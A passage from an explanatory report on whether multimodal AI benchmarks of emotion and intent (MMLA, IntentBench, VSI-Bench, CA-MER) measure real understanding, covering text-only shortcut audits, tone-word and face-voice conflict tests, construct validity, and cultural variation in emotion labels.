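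By contrast, training Qwen2-7B on the questions in MMMU, a test of university subjects, barely improves its performance. But GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the picture, presumably because its training data covered the subjects.

The team also fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, one of the models in MMLA, on 10,000 new questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7% to 57.1%) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9% to 44.7%). Because the gain was almost as large with the text alone, the higher score with the video is weak evidence that the model had become much better at judging space.

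VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning, such as distances and the sizes of rooms, so its results don't show how many shortcuts a test of emotion or intent contains. Templates also produce stronger regularities than questions that people write one by one. Researchers can still use the same method to check a social benchmark.

A model that had the video might have learned to judge a table's size from the picture, while a model without it would guess a typical size, and both could be right. The 18.8 points therefore don't prove that the model with the video learned only shortcuts. To make guessing less effective, the team removed the 54% of VSI-Bench's questions with the most predictable answers. On the remaining questions, fine-tuning added 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without, so more of the gain required the video than before. Having the video gave the fine-tuned model an advantage of 16.7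 points after this removal, compared with 12.4 when the same share of questions was removed at random.

A small gain in the Stress-Test doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound, because a stronger text-only model might find more shortcuts in the text. No text-only control can detect shortcuts in the picture, such as the face of a character who is nearly always sarcastic.

### The audit of IntentBench

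Yang and colleagues considered shortcuts when they built IntentBench, but *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* finds serious problems in the benchmark's 2,356 questions from Social-IQ 2.0.

The audit team gave these questions and their options, without the clips, to four small text-only models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. All four chose the right answer to 616 questions, which is 26% of the Social-IQ questions and about 23% of the whole benchmark. With four options per question, four models guessing independently at random would all be right on only one question in 256. Requiring all four to be right is a strict test. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 55.1% on the full benchmark without the clips, not far below its 64.6% with them.

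Yang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by replacing options with answers to other questions. The audit team restored the original options in the 1,264 affected questions and compared the two versions.

| Result on the 1,264 questions | Original options (%) | Swapped options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four text-only models right | 39.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B right, with video and sound | 84.7 | 74.8 |
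| HumanOmniV2 right, with video and sound | 88.1 | 75.9 |

The swaps made the questions slightly easier for the text-only models, probably because the new options often didn't fit the question. They made the questions harder for models given the clip, probably because the new options were true of the scene. This suggests that the multimodal models use the clip, even if they sometimes match an option to the scene instead of answering the question. The comparison isn't exact, because the first row counts unanimous answers and the other two give ordinary accuracy. Running Qwen2.5-Omni on both versions without the clip would settle the matter.

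Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to find easy questions, and it evidently identified many of them, but swapping an option left them easy. Of the 616 questions that all four models answered, 536 had a swapped option. Among the questions without swaps, all four models were right on only about 7%.

Choosing difficult videos didn't filter out the easy questions either, because Yang and colleagues selected whole videos, including their easy questions. With the original options, all four text-only models were right on 24.4% of the questions in IntentBench and on 24.2% of a random sample from the rest of Social-IQ 2.0. The shortcuts therefore come largely from Social-IQ 2.0. Yang and colleagues may have missed this because they used GPT-4o both to find the difficult questions and to measure how much harder the benchmark had become.

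Another 192 questions, about 7% of the benchmark, were broken. In 57 of them, an option had been swapped, sometimes for one identical to the correct answer. The other 135 had faults that came from Social-IQ 2.0. Some had two nearly identical options, and others had gold answers such as "this is a test" and "N/A (Wrong video clip)".

To find broken questions, the team ranked all 2,356 by how suspicious they looked, using automatic checks, flags from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the errors of the team's own fine-tuned models. Team members then read down the list, watched the video when the text left them unsure, and stopped after 300 questions in a row without a fault. By then they had checked more than half the questions, but a few broken ones may remain among the rest. Using their own models' errors in the ranking could have slightly favoured similar models, because a faulty question was more likely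 to be removed if those models got it wrong.

The cleaned benchmark, IntentBench-Prime, has two versions. The Clean version leaves out the broken questions, and the Hard version also leaves out those that all four text-only models answered correctly. The team only removed questions, so anyone with a model's saved IntentBench answers can calculate its new scores without running the model again. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B without further training.

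| Version | Questions | Question and options only (%) | With video and sound (%) | Advantage of the clip (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentBench | 2,689 | 55.1 | 64.6 | 9.5 |
| IntentBench-Prime, Clean | 2,497 | 57.9 | 67.8 | 9.9 |
| IntentBench-Prime, Hard | 1,899 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 16.3 |

The clip matters more on the Hard version, partly because that version leaves out questions that text-only models could answer. Even there, the model scores 46.9% without the clip, compared with about 28% for guessing.

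### Question, caption and clip

The audit then tests what a model can learn from the questions alone. The team fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on training questions from Social-IQ 2.0 and from EMER, the source of IntentBench's emotion questions. One copy received only the question and options, another also received a written caption of the video, and the third received the video and sound instead of the caption. A separate model, ASID-Captioner, wrote the captions without seeing the questions. The table shows how each copy scored on the Hard version when given the same kind of input as in training.

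| Input | Untrained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 46.9 | 62.0 | 15.1 |
| Question, options and caption | 62.1 | 68.6 | 6.5 |
| Question, options, video and sound | 63.2 | 69.5 | 6.3 |
| Advantage of the clip over the question alone | 16.3 | 7.5 | |

The model scored 62.0% after fine-tuning without the clip, almost as much as the model that had the clip but no fine-tuning. The Hard version therefore still contains many regularities that a model can learn from similar questions. Filtering the benchmark with four models that hadn't been fine-tuned couldn't reveal these regularities, for the same reason that a simple control passed VSI-Bench.

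The clip's advantage fell from 16.3 to 7.5 points. With about 1,900 questions, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 3 points, or somewhat more because many questions share a video. The fine-tuned model therefore gets some answers from the clip that it couldn't get from the question.

The 7.5 points are the net benefit of the clip once the model has learned the shortcuts, and the model may use the clip on many more questions than that. Suppose a question asks why a woman leaves the room. The model without the clip may have learned that answers naming a feeling are usually right, while the model with the clip may respond to her crying. Both choose "because she is upset", so the question adds nothing to the clip's measured advantage, even though one model used the clip. The smaller advantage after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the model uses the clip less than half as much.

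The starting figure of 16.3 points may also be too high. An untrained model may do badly on questions about a missing video because the situation is unfamiliar, so some of the 15.1-point gain from training could come from getting used to the format. The audit team does not settle how much of the gain comes from the format and how much from patterns in the two source datasets.

A more direct test would be to pair the text with a clip of a different speaker and count how many of the fine-tuned model's answers change. If almost none did, the model would have to be relying on the text.

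The emotion questions contain especially strong patterns. Without the clip, fine-tuning doubled the score from 37.7% to 75.8%, which is higher than the 71.4% the model scored with the clip before fine-tuning. These questions give partial credit, so a model that ticked all six emotions when four were right would have an F1 of 80%. The fine-tuned model may have learned how many emotions to tick and which ones are usually right. The clip still raised the fine-tuned score to 86.8%, though there are only 133 of these questions. On the questions about lying, the clip made no visible difference, as all three fine-tuned copies scored between 60.0% and 60.7%.

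The captioned version came within about a point of the version with the clip, both before and after training. This shows that Qwen2.5-Omni gets hardly any more from the video and sound than from a general written description of them. It doesn't show that faces and voices are irrelevant, because a caption may mention that a man folds his arms or that a woman's voice shakes.

Either the questions rarely depend on details that a caption leaves out, or the model doesn't detect those details. ASID-Captioner is based on Qwen2.5-Omni, so the two may well miss the same details. Having some people answer from the captions and others from the videos would help to separate these explanations. If the people with the videos did much better, the missing details would matter and the model would be failing to use them.

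These results also don't isolate the effect of the face and the voice, because the clip contains the words people say and the question-only model doesn't receive them. Some of the 7.5 points may come from knowing what was said. Separating the words from the tone and expression would take a fourth version, trained on the question and a transcript.

Fine-tuning with clips may also teach models more than the patterns in these questions. The audit's plain fine-tuned model, trained on a wider mixture of data, gained 3.4 points on WorldSense and 3.1 on Daily-Omni, two general tests of understanding video with sound. Those tests come from other sources, so patterns in the Social-IQ and EMER questions can't explain the gains, although practice with multiple-choice questions might.

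### Multimodal and text-only models in MMLA

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enables multimodal models to use non-verbal cues, because these models consistently beat text-only models of similar size only after fine-tuning. The most closely matched pair is Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which adds video to a Qwen2 language model of the same size.

| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gain (points) |
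|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, text only | 48.45 | 66.15 | 17.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text and video | 47.12 | 67.60 | 20.48 |
| Lead of the multimodal model | −1.33 | +1.45 | 2.78 |

With fine-tuning, the multimodal model went from slightly behind the text-only model to slightly ahead of it, which fits the claim. But the text-only model gained 86% as much without any video. Even if the entire difference between the two gains came from reading faces, most of the multimodal model's improvement would be available from the transcripts.

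The results for individual tasks give the claim some support. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL-7B beat the text-only Qwen2-7B on eleven of the twelve tasks and trailed it by 4.0 points on the other, IEMOCAP's dialogue acts. Its largest lead was 5.8 points, on MIntRec, where a speaker's expression can distinguish a joke from a complaint. On therapist talk, which depends more on the words, it led by only 0.2 points. However, Qwen2-7B had only eight passes through MIntRec's training data, compared with up to 60 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

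The main weakness of this comparison is that Qwen2-VL had extra training on pictures as well as access to the video. The IntentBench audit shows how much a change of model can matter. On the Hard version, without any clips, the text-only model Granite-4.1-8B scored 41.5% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 46.9%. That 5.4-point gap is nearly four times Qwen2-VL's lead over Qwen2 in MMLA.

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, gave the same transcripts to GPT-5.2, which reads text, and to gpt-audio-1.5, which can also take sound but received none. The models' accuracies were within 1.5 points of each other on all three datasets. On one dataset, however, gpt-audio-1.5 made fewer errors on clips whose words and tone disagreed, while GPT-5.2 showed no clear pattern. If they had compared GPT-5.2 on text with gpt-audio-1.5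 on sound, Jing and Laban could have mistaken a difference between the models for an effect of the voice.

Keeping the model the same avoids this. The next table gives the accuracy of gpt-audio-1.5 with and without the voice, using a short prompt and a longer one with descriptions of each emotion and instructions for when words and tone conflict. eNTERFACE is a set of acted recordings in which people read sentences written to express a particular emotion.

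| Dataset and prompt | Transcript only (%) | Transcript and voice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE, short prompt | 84.7 | 87.3 |
| eNTERFACE, longer prompt | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| MELD, short prompt | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| MELD, longer prompt | 60.6 | 54.0 |

Adding the voice raised scores on the acted sentences and lowered them on the dialogue from *Friends* (MELD). The scores leave out unusable answers, which made up about 5% of the total on MELD when the model received sound and none when it didn't. The MELD scores with and without sound therefore cover slightly different sets of clips, but this is unlikely to explain the whole 6.6-point drop with the longer prompt.

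A model's answers can also depend on the voice without becoming more accurate. When Jing and Laban added sound to the transcripts for GLM-4-Voice, more than a third of its answers on eNTERFACE changed, but its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 62.7% with the short prompt and barely changed with the longer one. Anyone who looked only at accuracy with the longer prompt could have concluded that the model ignored the voice. Testers should therefore report how many answers change as well as accuracy.

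The equivalent experiment for MMLA would fine-tune Qwen2-VL-7B with and without the video, using the same settings. Several runs of each version would show whether the difference exceeds ordinary variation between runs. Because the experiment would not include sound, it could at most show that the model uses what is visible.

### When the words and the voice disagree

If a person says "I'm so happy" in a happy voice, a model that uses only the words gets the same answer as one that uses the tone. *When Text Misleads* (2026) notes that most tests of audio models use cues that agree or add to each other. Tests with conflicting cues show which one a model relies on. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives the example "Well done—now we're both trapped", said angrily. With Whisper, a speech model that relies heavily on the words, the predicted emotion was "happy".

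*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested four speech models on synthetic speech in which the words and tone often conflicted. Three speech generators each produced 104 sentences, which were angry, happy, sad or neutral in meaning, in all four tones. This gave 1,248 recordings, a quarter of which had matching words and tone. The prompt told the models to judge the tone and ignore the meaning.

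When a sentence stated an emotion, as in "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", the models identified the tone correctly in 25% to 29% of the recordings. They scored close to the 25% expected from guessing because they gave the emotion of the words 80% to 100% of the time, and the words matched the tone in only a quarter of the recordings. With neutral sentences, the best model, Audio Flamingo 3, identified the tone in about 38% to 41% of the recordings, so it could make some use of the voice when the words expressed no emotion.

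Some of the errors are due to the recordings. People recognised the intended tone in 39% of the recordings from the weakest generator and 62% of those from the best, compared with 71% for real speech. But a conventional emotion recogniser that works from the sound scored between 46% and 53%, so the recordings contained usable evidence that the language models missed or overrode. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other kinds of speech model. Most of the systems it compares do well on ordinary datasets but lose accuracy when the words and tone conflict, as in a soldier's loving last message to his parents, spoken in a fearful voice.

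Deliberately created conflicts may be sharper than those in ordinary speech. Jing and Laban instead measured conflict in existing recordings. They placed the words and the voice of each clip on scales of valence, arousal and dominance, and converted the distance between them into a conflict score. The scores agreed fairly well with people's judgements (rank correlation 0.65).

When given the voice, gpt-audio-1.5 made more errors on conflicting clips in all three datasets. A one-standard-deviation increase in the conflict score raised the odds of an error by 25% on eNTERFACE, 20% on MOSEI and 15% on MELD. For a typical MELD clip, this would mean an error rate of about 45% instead of 42%.

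Jing and Laban attribute this to the difficulty of combining two channels that disagree. The evidence is good for eNTERFACE, where the model made fewer errors on conflicting clips than on others when it had only the transcript, and more when it also had the voice. It is weaker for MOSEI, where the increase in errors was just as large without the voice, and for MELD, where the difference was too small to be reliable. Conflicting clips in those two datasets may simply be harder, for example because their words are misleading on their own.

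### When the face and the voice disagree

In video, the face and the voice can also conflict. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CA-MER, a set of 1,500 clips from films and television. In 500 clips the face shows the true emotion and the voice doesn't, in another 500 the reverse is true, and in the rest they agree. One example shows a man whose wife has lost her memory and no longer recognises him. He speaks calmly, but his face shows deep sorrow.

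| Model | Input besides text | Face is right (%) | Voice is right (%) | Both agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | sound | 29.4 | 53.4 | 47.7 |
| Chat-UniVi | video | 43.4 | 42.3 | 50.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | video and sound | 49.4 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | video and sound | 47.7 | 59.9 | 59.2 |
| MoSEAR | video and sound | 58.4 | 65.3 | 67.7 |

SALMONN receives no picture, so it does very badly, as expected, when only the face indicates the right answer. Emotion-LLaMA receives both picture and sound but still scores 12 points lower when it has to rely on the face. Han and colleagues conclude that such models rely too much on sound.

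The models may be relying on the words rather than the tone of voice. Chat-UniVi receives no sound, yet it scores almost the same on clips where the face is misleading as on the other set, presumably because the subtitles help it. If the words in those clips often agree with the voice, a model that relies on the words would appear to rely on the sound. The labels are also not fully independent of the models, because GPT-4o and Emotion-LLaMA generated them before three people checked them.

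Han and colleagues found a technical cause for the imbalance. Emotion-LLaMA represents the picture with 256 tokens and the sound with only one. When the model named an emotion, it gave the sound token far more weight than any picture token, perhaps because one summary is easier to use than hundreds of details. The team then trained versions with up to 256 copies of the sound token, which added no new information. With more copies, the model did better when the face was right and worse when the voice was right, until it favoured the face. MoSEAR, the team's own model, shifts some of the weight from sound to picture when the sound dominates, and has separate components for visual and other input. It reduces the 12-point gap to 7 points and also scores higher when the two channels agree.

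## What a score can show about understanding

MMLA's fine-tuned models average below 70%, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that current models understand complex human language poorly. A reader who sees Qwen2-VL-72B's 86.3% on MIntRec might conclude the opposite. Both conclusions rest on the same argument:

1. The gold labels capture what the speaker means or feels.
2. Choosing the right label takes an understanding of the speaker.
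3. The model chooses the right label for most clips (or fails to).
4. Therefore the model understands the speaker (or doesn't).

### High scores and low scores need different assumptions

The second premise supports only inferring understanding from a high score. Inferring a lack of understanding from a low score requires the converse, that a model which understands the speaker will choose the right label. Either assumption can be true without the other.

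In a zero-shot test, understanding a conversation is often not enough to label it correctly. A person could understand every word of a counselling session and still mislabel the client's remarks without the annotators' definitions. The models that MMLA tested zero-shot didn't have those definitions either.

After fine-tuning, the second premise is the doubtful one, because shortcuts and familiar speakers can raise a model's score even if it could not interpret the same remark from a stranger.

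Bayes' rule shows how much a score should change someone's opinion. If U means that the model understands and H means that it scores high, then

$$\frac{P(U \mid H)}{P(\neg U \mid H)} = \frac{P(H \mid U)}{P(H \mid \neg U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\neg U)}$$

Suppose 90% of models that understand would score high on a benchmark, but so would 60% of models that don't, because they can use shortcuts. Someone who starts out giving a model a 50% chance of understanding should raise that to only 60% after a high score, but lower it to 20% after a low one. If better controls meant that only 10% of models without understanding scored high, a high score would raise the chance to 90%. These figures are invented, and understanding comes in degrees, but the calculation shows why a low score on a benchmark with known shortcuts can be more informative than a high one.

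### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they cannot observe traits such as personality directly. They developed the concept of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept to language-model benchmarks and defines it as how well a score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

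A test first needs internal validity, which *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) defines as being able to attribute a result to the factor under study, without interference from other factors. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer sums by tapping its hoof. It was actually watching its questioners, who relaxed slightly when it reached the right number, and it failed when they didn't know the answer. Its taps were good evidence that a horse can read human posture, but not that it can do arithmetic. A benchmark score may likewise measure a real ability other than the one the benchmark is named after.

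Bean and colleagues list several further kinds of validity. The table applies them to MMLA.

| Kind of validity | Question | Applied to MMLA |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a measure of the ability? | People speak, and the model names what they mean |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the ability? | It covers six dimensions, but only one utterance at a time |
| Ecological | Does it resemble real use? | Actors speak in about three quarters of the test items |
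| Predictive | Do scores forecast later performance? | Better models should also do better with new counselling clients |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with those on similar tests? | Good sarcasm scores should go with good scores on other sarcasm datasets |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from those on unrelated tests? | Emotion scores shouldn't simply follow mathematics scores |

Discriminant validity may be the hardest of these to establish. In the experiments on equal preparation by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, model rankings on 24 text benchmarks covering different subjects became much more similar after fine-tuning. That is reassuring for anyone who wants a general ranking, but if a test of emotion ranks models in the same order as a test of mathematics, it may mostly measure general ability rather than understanding of emotion.

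Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their test with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review left out benchmarks that need sound or video, so these figures don't directly describe MMLA and related benchmarks. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Still, tests of emotion and intent probably face greater problems than the average benchmark, because "emotion" has several competing definitions and video adds more cues that models could use as shortcuts.

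The review also recommends testing secondary skills, such as keeping to a strict answer format, separately from the ability itself.

### Three things an emotion label can stand for

Zhang and colleagues define emotion as the speaker's internal psychological state, but MELD's gold labels record how at least two of three annotators judged the scene. In their survey, Wu and colleagues distinguish tasks that concern visible expressions, the emotions that viewers attribute to a person, and the state that the person experiences. For tasks about experienced states, researchers usually take the gold label from the person's own report or from the material used to provoke the emotion.

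For the client who says "Great idea" about his drinking diary, the three targets might give three different answers.

| Target | How to obtain the gold label | Possible result for the client |
|---|---|---|
| What he feels | Ask him afterwards | ashamed |
| What he displays | Describe his face, gaze and voice | eyes on the ceiling, flat pitch |
| What observers would say | Ask several people who watch the clip | angry |

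A model that answers "angry" correctly predicts the observers' label but misidentifies what the client feels. That is enough for a film studio that wants to know how an audience will interpret a scene, but not for a counsellor, who needs to know that the client is ashamed.

A sitcom character is fictional, and the actor may not feel the emotion they portray, so the nearest thing to a felt emotion is what the writers and the actor meant to convey. Vaiani, Cagliero and Garza used recordings in which people reported their own reactions to short videos. These recordings are a closer test of whether a model detects what people feel.

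In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) say that an observer recognises an emotion only if the other person is verifiably in that state, and they argue that no objective measure can verify it. When people are angry, for example, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and patterns of brain activity that identify an emotion in one study fail to do so in the next. Self-reports are also imperfect, since people can be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. Accuracy in these studies is therefore agreement between human judgements. Benchmark accuracy is also a measure of agreement, so a model that scores 69% on MELD has matched the majority's opinion on 69% of the clips.

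### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

The difference between felt and perceived emotion would matter little if observers could reliably read feelings from faces. Many emotion datasets use Ekman's categories, and his theory of basic emotions holds that each of these emotions has a characteristic expression shared by people everywhere. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts the classic evidence, which comes from Papua New Guinea. Ekman asked members of a community without writing to show how they would look if, for instance, their child had died. Americans identified these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably identified expressions posed by Americans.

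Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on how people's faces move when something provokes an emotion. In an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the predicted expression appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between expression and emotion was 0.31. People scowl in anger more often than chance, but they usually do something else, and they also scowl when concentrating or confused. In a later analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of 0.13 for complete expressions.

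Defenders of basic emotions draw a different conclusion from such numbers. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, argues that their data show an association up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It adds that the association would have been larger if the analysis had included some of the studies it left out, such as those comparing the same person's face at different times.

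Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Suppose a person is angry 10% of the time and scowls in 22% of angry moments and 5% of the others. A scowl then raises the chance of anger from 10% to about 33%, which is a substantial effect. But the person isn't angry in about two of every three scowls, and most angry moments involve no scowl. The 5% is invented, and Barrett and colleagues point out that most studies don't report how often an expression appears without its emotion. A benchmark has to label individual clips, so the low reliability matters more here than the size of the average effect.

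Defenders of the theory have also revised it. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression and look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch as well. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples of emotions that seem to have no distinct facial expression. This revision supports testing models on several channels at once. It also makes MMLA's silent clips seem less suitable, since both sides now consider the face an incomplete guide to emotion.

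Acted expressions may also differ from the ones people make when they feel an emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. But in the laboratory studies described by Barrett and colleagues, fear was the only emotion whose predicted expression appeared no more often than chance. A model that learns what fear looks like from films and television may therefore learn an expression that frightened people rarely make.

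In the actor study, people also judged the same photograph differently when they knew the scenario. This is further evidence that leaving out the preceding scene, as MMLA does, can remove the information that determines the label.

### Transfer to other datasets

Success on material that a model wasn't trained for is better evidence of understanding, because conventions and familiar casts are less likely to help. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* tested models trained on the IntentBench sources on two other benchmarks, WorldSense (3,172 questions) and Daily-Omni (1,197 questions). Every model in the table started as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

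| Version | IntentBench (%) | WorldSense (%) | Daily-Omni (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.6 | 45.4 | 62.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning, LoRA | 70.6 | 48.8 | 65.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning, full | 70.5 | 46.7 | 62.1 |
| AffectOmni | 69.9 | 48.8 | 61.9 |
| HumanOmniV2 | 69.3 | 47.1 | 58.5 |

The four trained versions differ by at most 1.3 points on IntentBench but by up to 6.7 points on Daily-Omni. The two plain versions, which used the same questions, score almost the same on IntentBench, yet only the LoRA version's Daily-Omni score improved. So a model's score on the benchmark it was trained for poorly predicts its scores on others.

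HumanOmniV2 summarises the scene before it reasons. On Daily-Omni's questions about understanding context, it scored 51.8%, compared with 58.6% for the original model and 60.1% for plain fine-tuning with LoRA. It scored 1.5 points lower than the original model on 30-second videos and 6.0 points lower on 60-second ones, possibly because its summaries leave out more of a longer scene.

The gains from plain fine-tuning are evidence of transfer, but not specifically of social understanding. Both benchmarks are general, and the training data included general questions as well as social ones, so the model may only have become better at combining picture and sound. To test social transfer, researchers could train the model only on Social-IQ questions and test it on, for example, sarcasm in an unfamiliar series. Several training runs would also help, because a gain of 3.1 points on Daily-Omni is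 only about 37 questions.

Programs lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images even when they only detect individual facial movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and don't name an emotion. Barrett and colleagues report that, compared with human coders, the best programs were about 99% accurate on new images from the database they had trained on and about 90% accurate on other laboratory images. In a 2017 competition with everyday images, accuracy was below 83%. Current systems are probably better, but the pattern shows why testing a system on the kind of footage it was trained on is likely to overstate its performance.

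### Other languages and cultures

The text-only part of *MMAFFBen* includes a direct comparison across languages. Liu and colleagues asked models to rate how strongly Twitter posts express anger, fear, joy and sadness, and measured how closely their ratings correlated with human ratings. In the table, 100 is a perfect correlation.

| Model | Emotion training | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
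| EmoLlama-7B | English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none for this test | 71.4 | 73.0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none for this test | 36.8 | 29.0 | 21.6 |
| MMAFFLM-7B, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | many languages, including all three | 70.3 | 69.8 | 62.1 |

EmoLlama, which was fine-tuned for emotion in English, leads GPT-4o-mini by 8.5 points in English, matches it in Spanish and trails it by 20.9 in Arabic. On a related task, choosing which of eleven emotions a post expresses, its lead in F1 shrinks from 14.6 points in English to 1.0 in Spanish. So fine-tuning's advantage largely disappears even in a language that EmoLlama still handles fairly well.

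The fall in Arabic is harder to interpret. EmoLlama may have learned English phrases that go with anger, or it may understand anger well and Arabic badly. Its correlation for how positive or negative a post is falls much less, from 85.6 to 74.5, so it must understand a good deal of the Arabic. This suggests that specific emotions transfer less well than a general sense of positive and negative. The posts also differ between languages, so some of the gap may come from harder examples.

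The gold label for an expression can differ between cultures. *The relational ground of emotion* cites a study in which Trobriand Islanders, from Papua New Guinea, interpreted the face that Western researchers call fearful as threatening or aggressive. If so, a model that labels the face "fear" agrees with the Western researchers but not with the Trobriand Islanders. Accuracy measured against American annotators' labels can't show which group the model would match, or whether it could detect that the answer depends on who is asked.

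Testers could have annotators in several countries label the same clips, then score a model against each group's labels. Hume AI, a company that sells models for analysing voices, lists among its publications a study of what facial expressions convey in six countries, and data of this kind would allow such a comparison. Two of the company's researchers argue, with Keltner, that emotions are blends of more than twenty states. If they are right, some of the apparent disagreement between groups may come from making each annotator choose a single word.

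Liu and colleagues suggest that their Qwen-based models favour East Asian faces, because the models did well on a set of Chinese photographs. But the team had trained the models on photographs from that set. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored an F1 of 36.9% on the Chinese faces and 32.5% on a larger set collected elsewhere. The difference was similar for GPT-4o-mini (61.0% and 58.3%). With only 174 Chinese photographs in the test, these results are very weak evidence of a cultural bias.

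### Whether the right behaviour is enough

Some would say that consistent success across varied, controlled tests is all that "understanding" can mean for a benchmark. People attribute understanding to each other from what they say and do, without examining anyone's brain. If a model interpreted new speakers correctly, in several languages, and could answer follow-up questions about them, no further test could check the claim that it still didn't understand. Clever Hans fits this view too, because investigators exposed him with a better behavioural test, in which the people asking the questions didn't know the answers.

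A suitable test would use pairs of clips with the same words, such as one client saying "Great idea" sincerely and another saying it sarcastically, and give the model credit only if it labels both correctly. A model that always gives the same answer to the same words would get 50% of the clips right but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs. A model that identifies each delivery correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get 64%. Scoring individual clips instead of pairs would shrink the gap between the first and last models from 64 percentage points to 30.

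The main objection is that every test is finite. Two models can give the same answers to 10,000 clips for different reasons and then disagree on the next one. Knowing what happens inside a model helps predict where it will fail, so internal evidence is relevant to whether the model understands. This evidence can also count in a model's favour. Iyer and colleagues found that models grouped comments by emotion internally even when they couldn't produce the permitted labels, and a purely behavioural test would have missed this.

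Another objection is that understanding a humiliated person involves knowing what humiliation is like. No set of answers could establish that a model knows this, because it might answer correctly just by having learned from novels and interviews how people describe the feeling.

The objection about finite tests is a good reason to study a model's internals alongside its answers, but it is compatible with a behavioural idea of understanding. The objection about experience requires a different idea, and a benchmark can't settle it. The behavioural standard is therefore the workable one for claims based on benchmarks. It is far more demanding than current practice. The scores of 69% on MMLA and 86% on MIntRec don't meet it, because the tests behind them weren't varied and controlled enough.

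### Claims and the evidence they need

Most claims about these models are weaker than "understands the speaker", and each needs a separate comparison to support it. For each claim, the last column gives a result that people could easily mistake for sufficient evidence.

| Claim | Comparison that would support it | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without training | Zero-shot accuracy and macro-F1 on clips like the user's own, against the majority baseline, with unusable answers counted as wrong | A higher rank than other models |
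| Can be trained to do it | Fine-tuned against zero-shot scores, with label definitions in both prompts, on speakers and shows absent from training | A large gain on the same cast |
| Uses the voice | The same model trained and tested with and without sound, with the transcript in both cases, including clips where words and tone conflict | A lead over a different, text-only model |
| Knows what the speaker feels | Agreement with speakers' own reports, against human observers' agreement with the same reports | Agreement with annotators |
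| Works in another culture | Scores against local annotators, compared with how well those annotators agree with each other | A good score on translated text |
| Understands the speaker | Consistent success on new datasets, reworded questions and same-word pairs, against text-only controls and against people given the same evidence | High accuracy on one benchmark |
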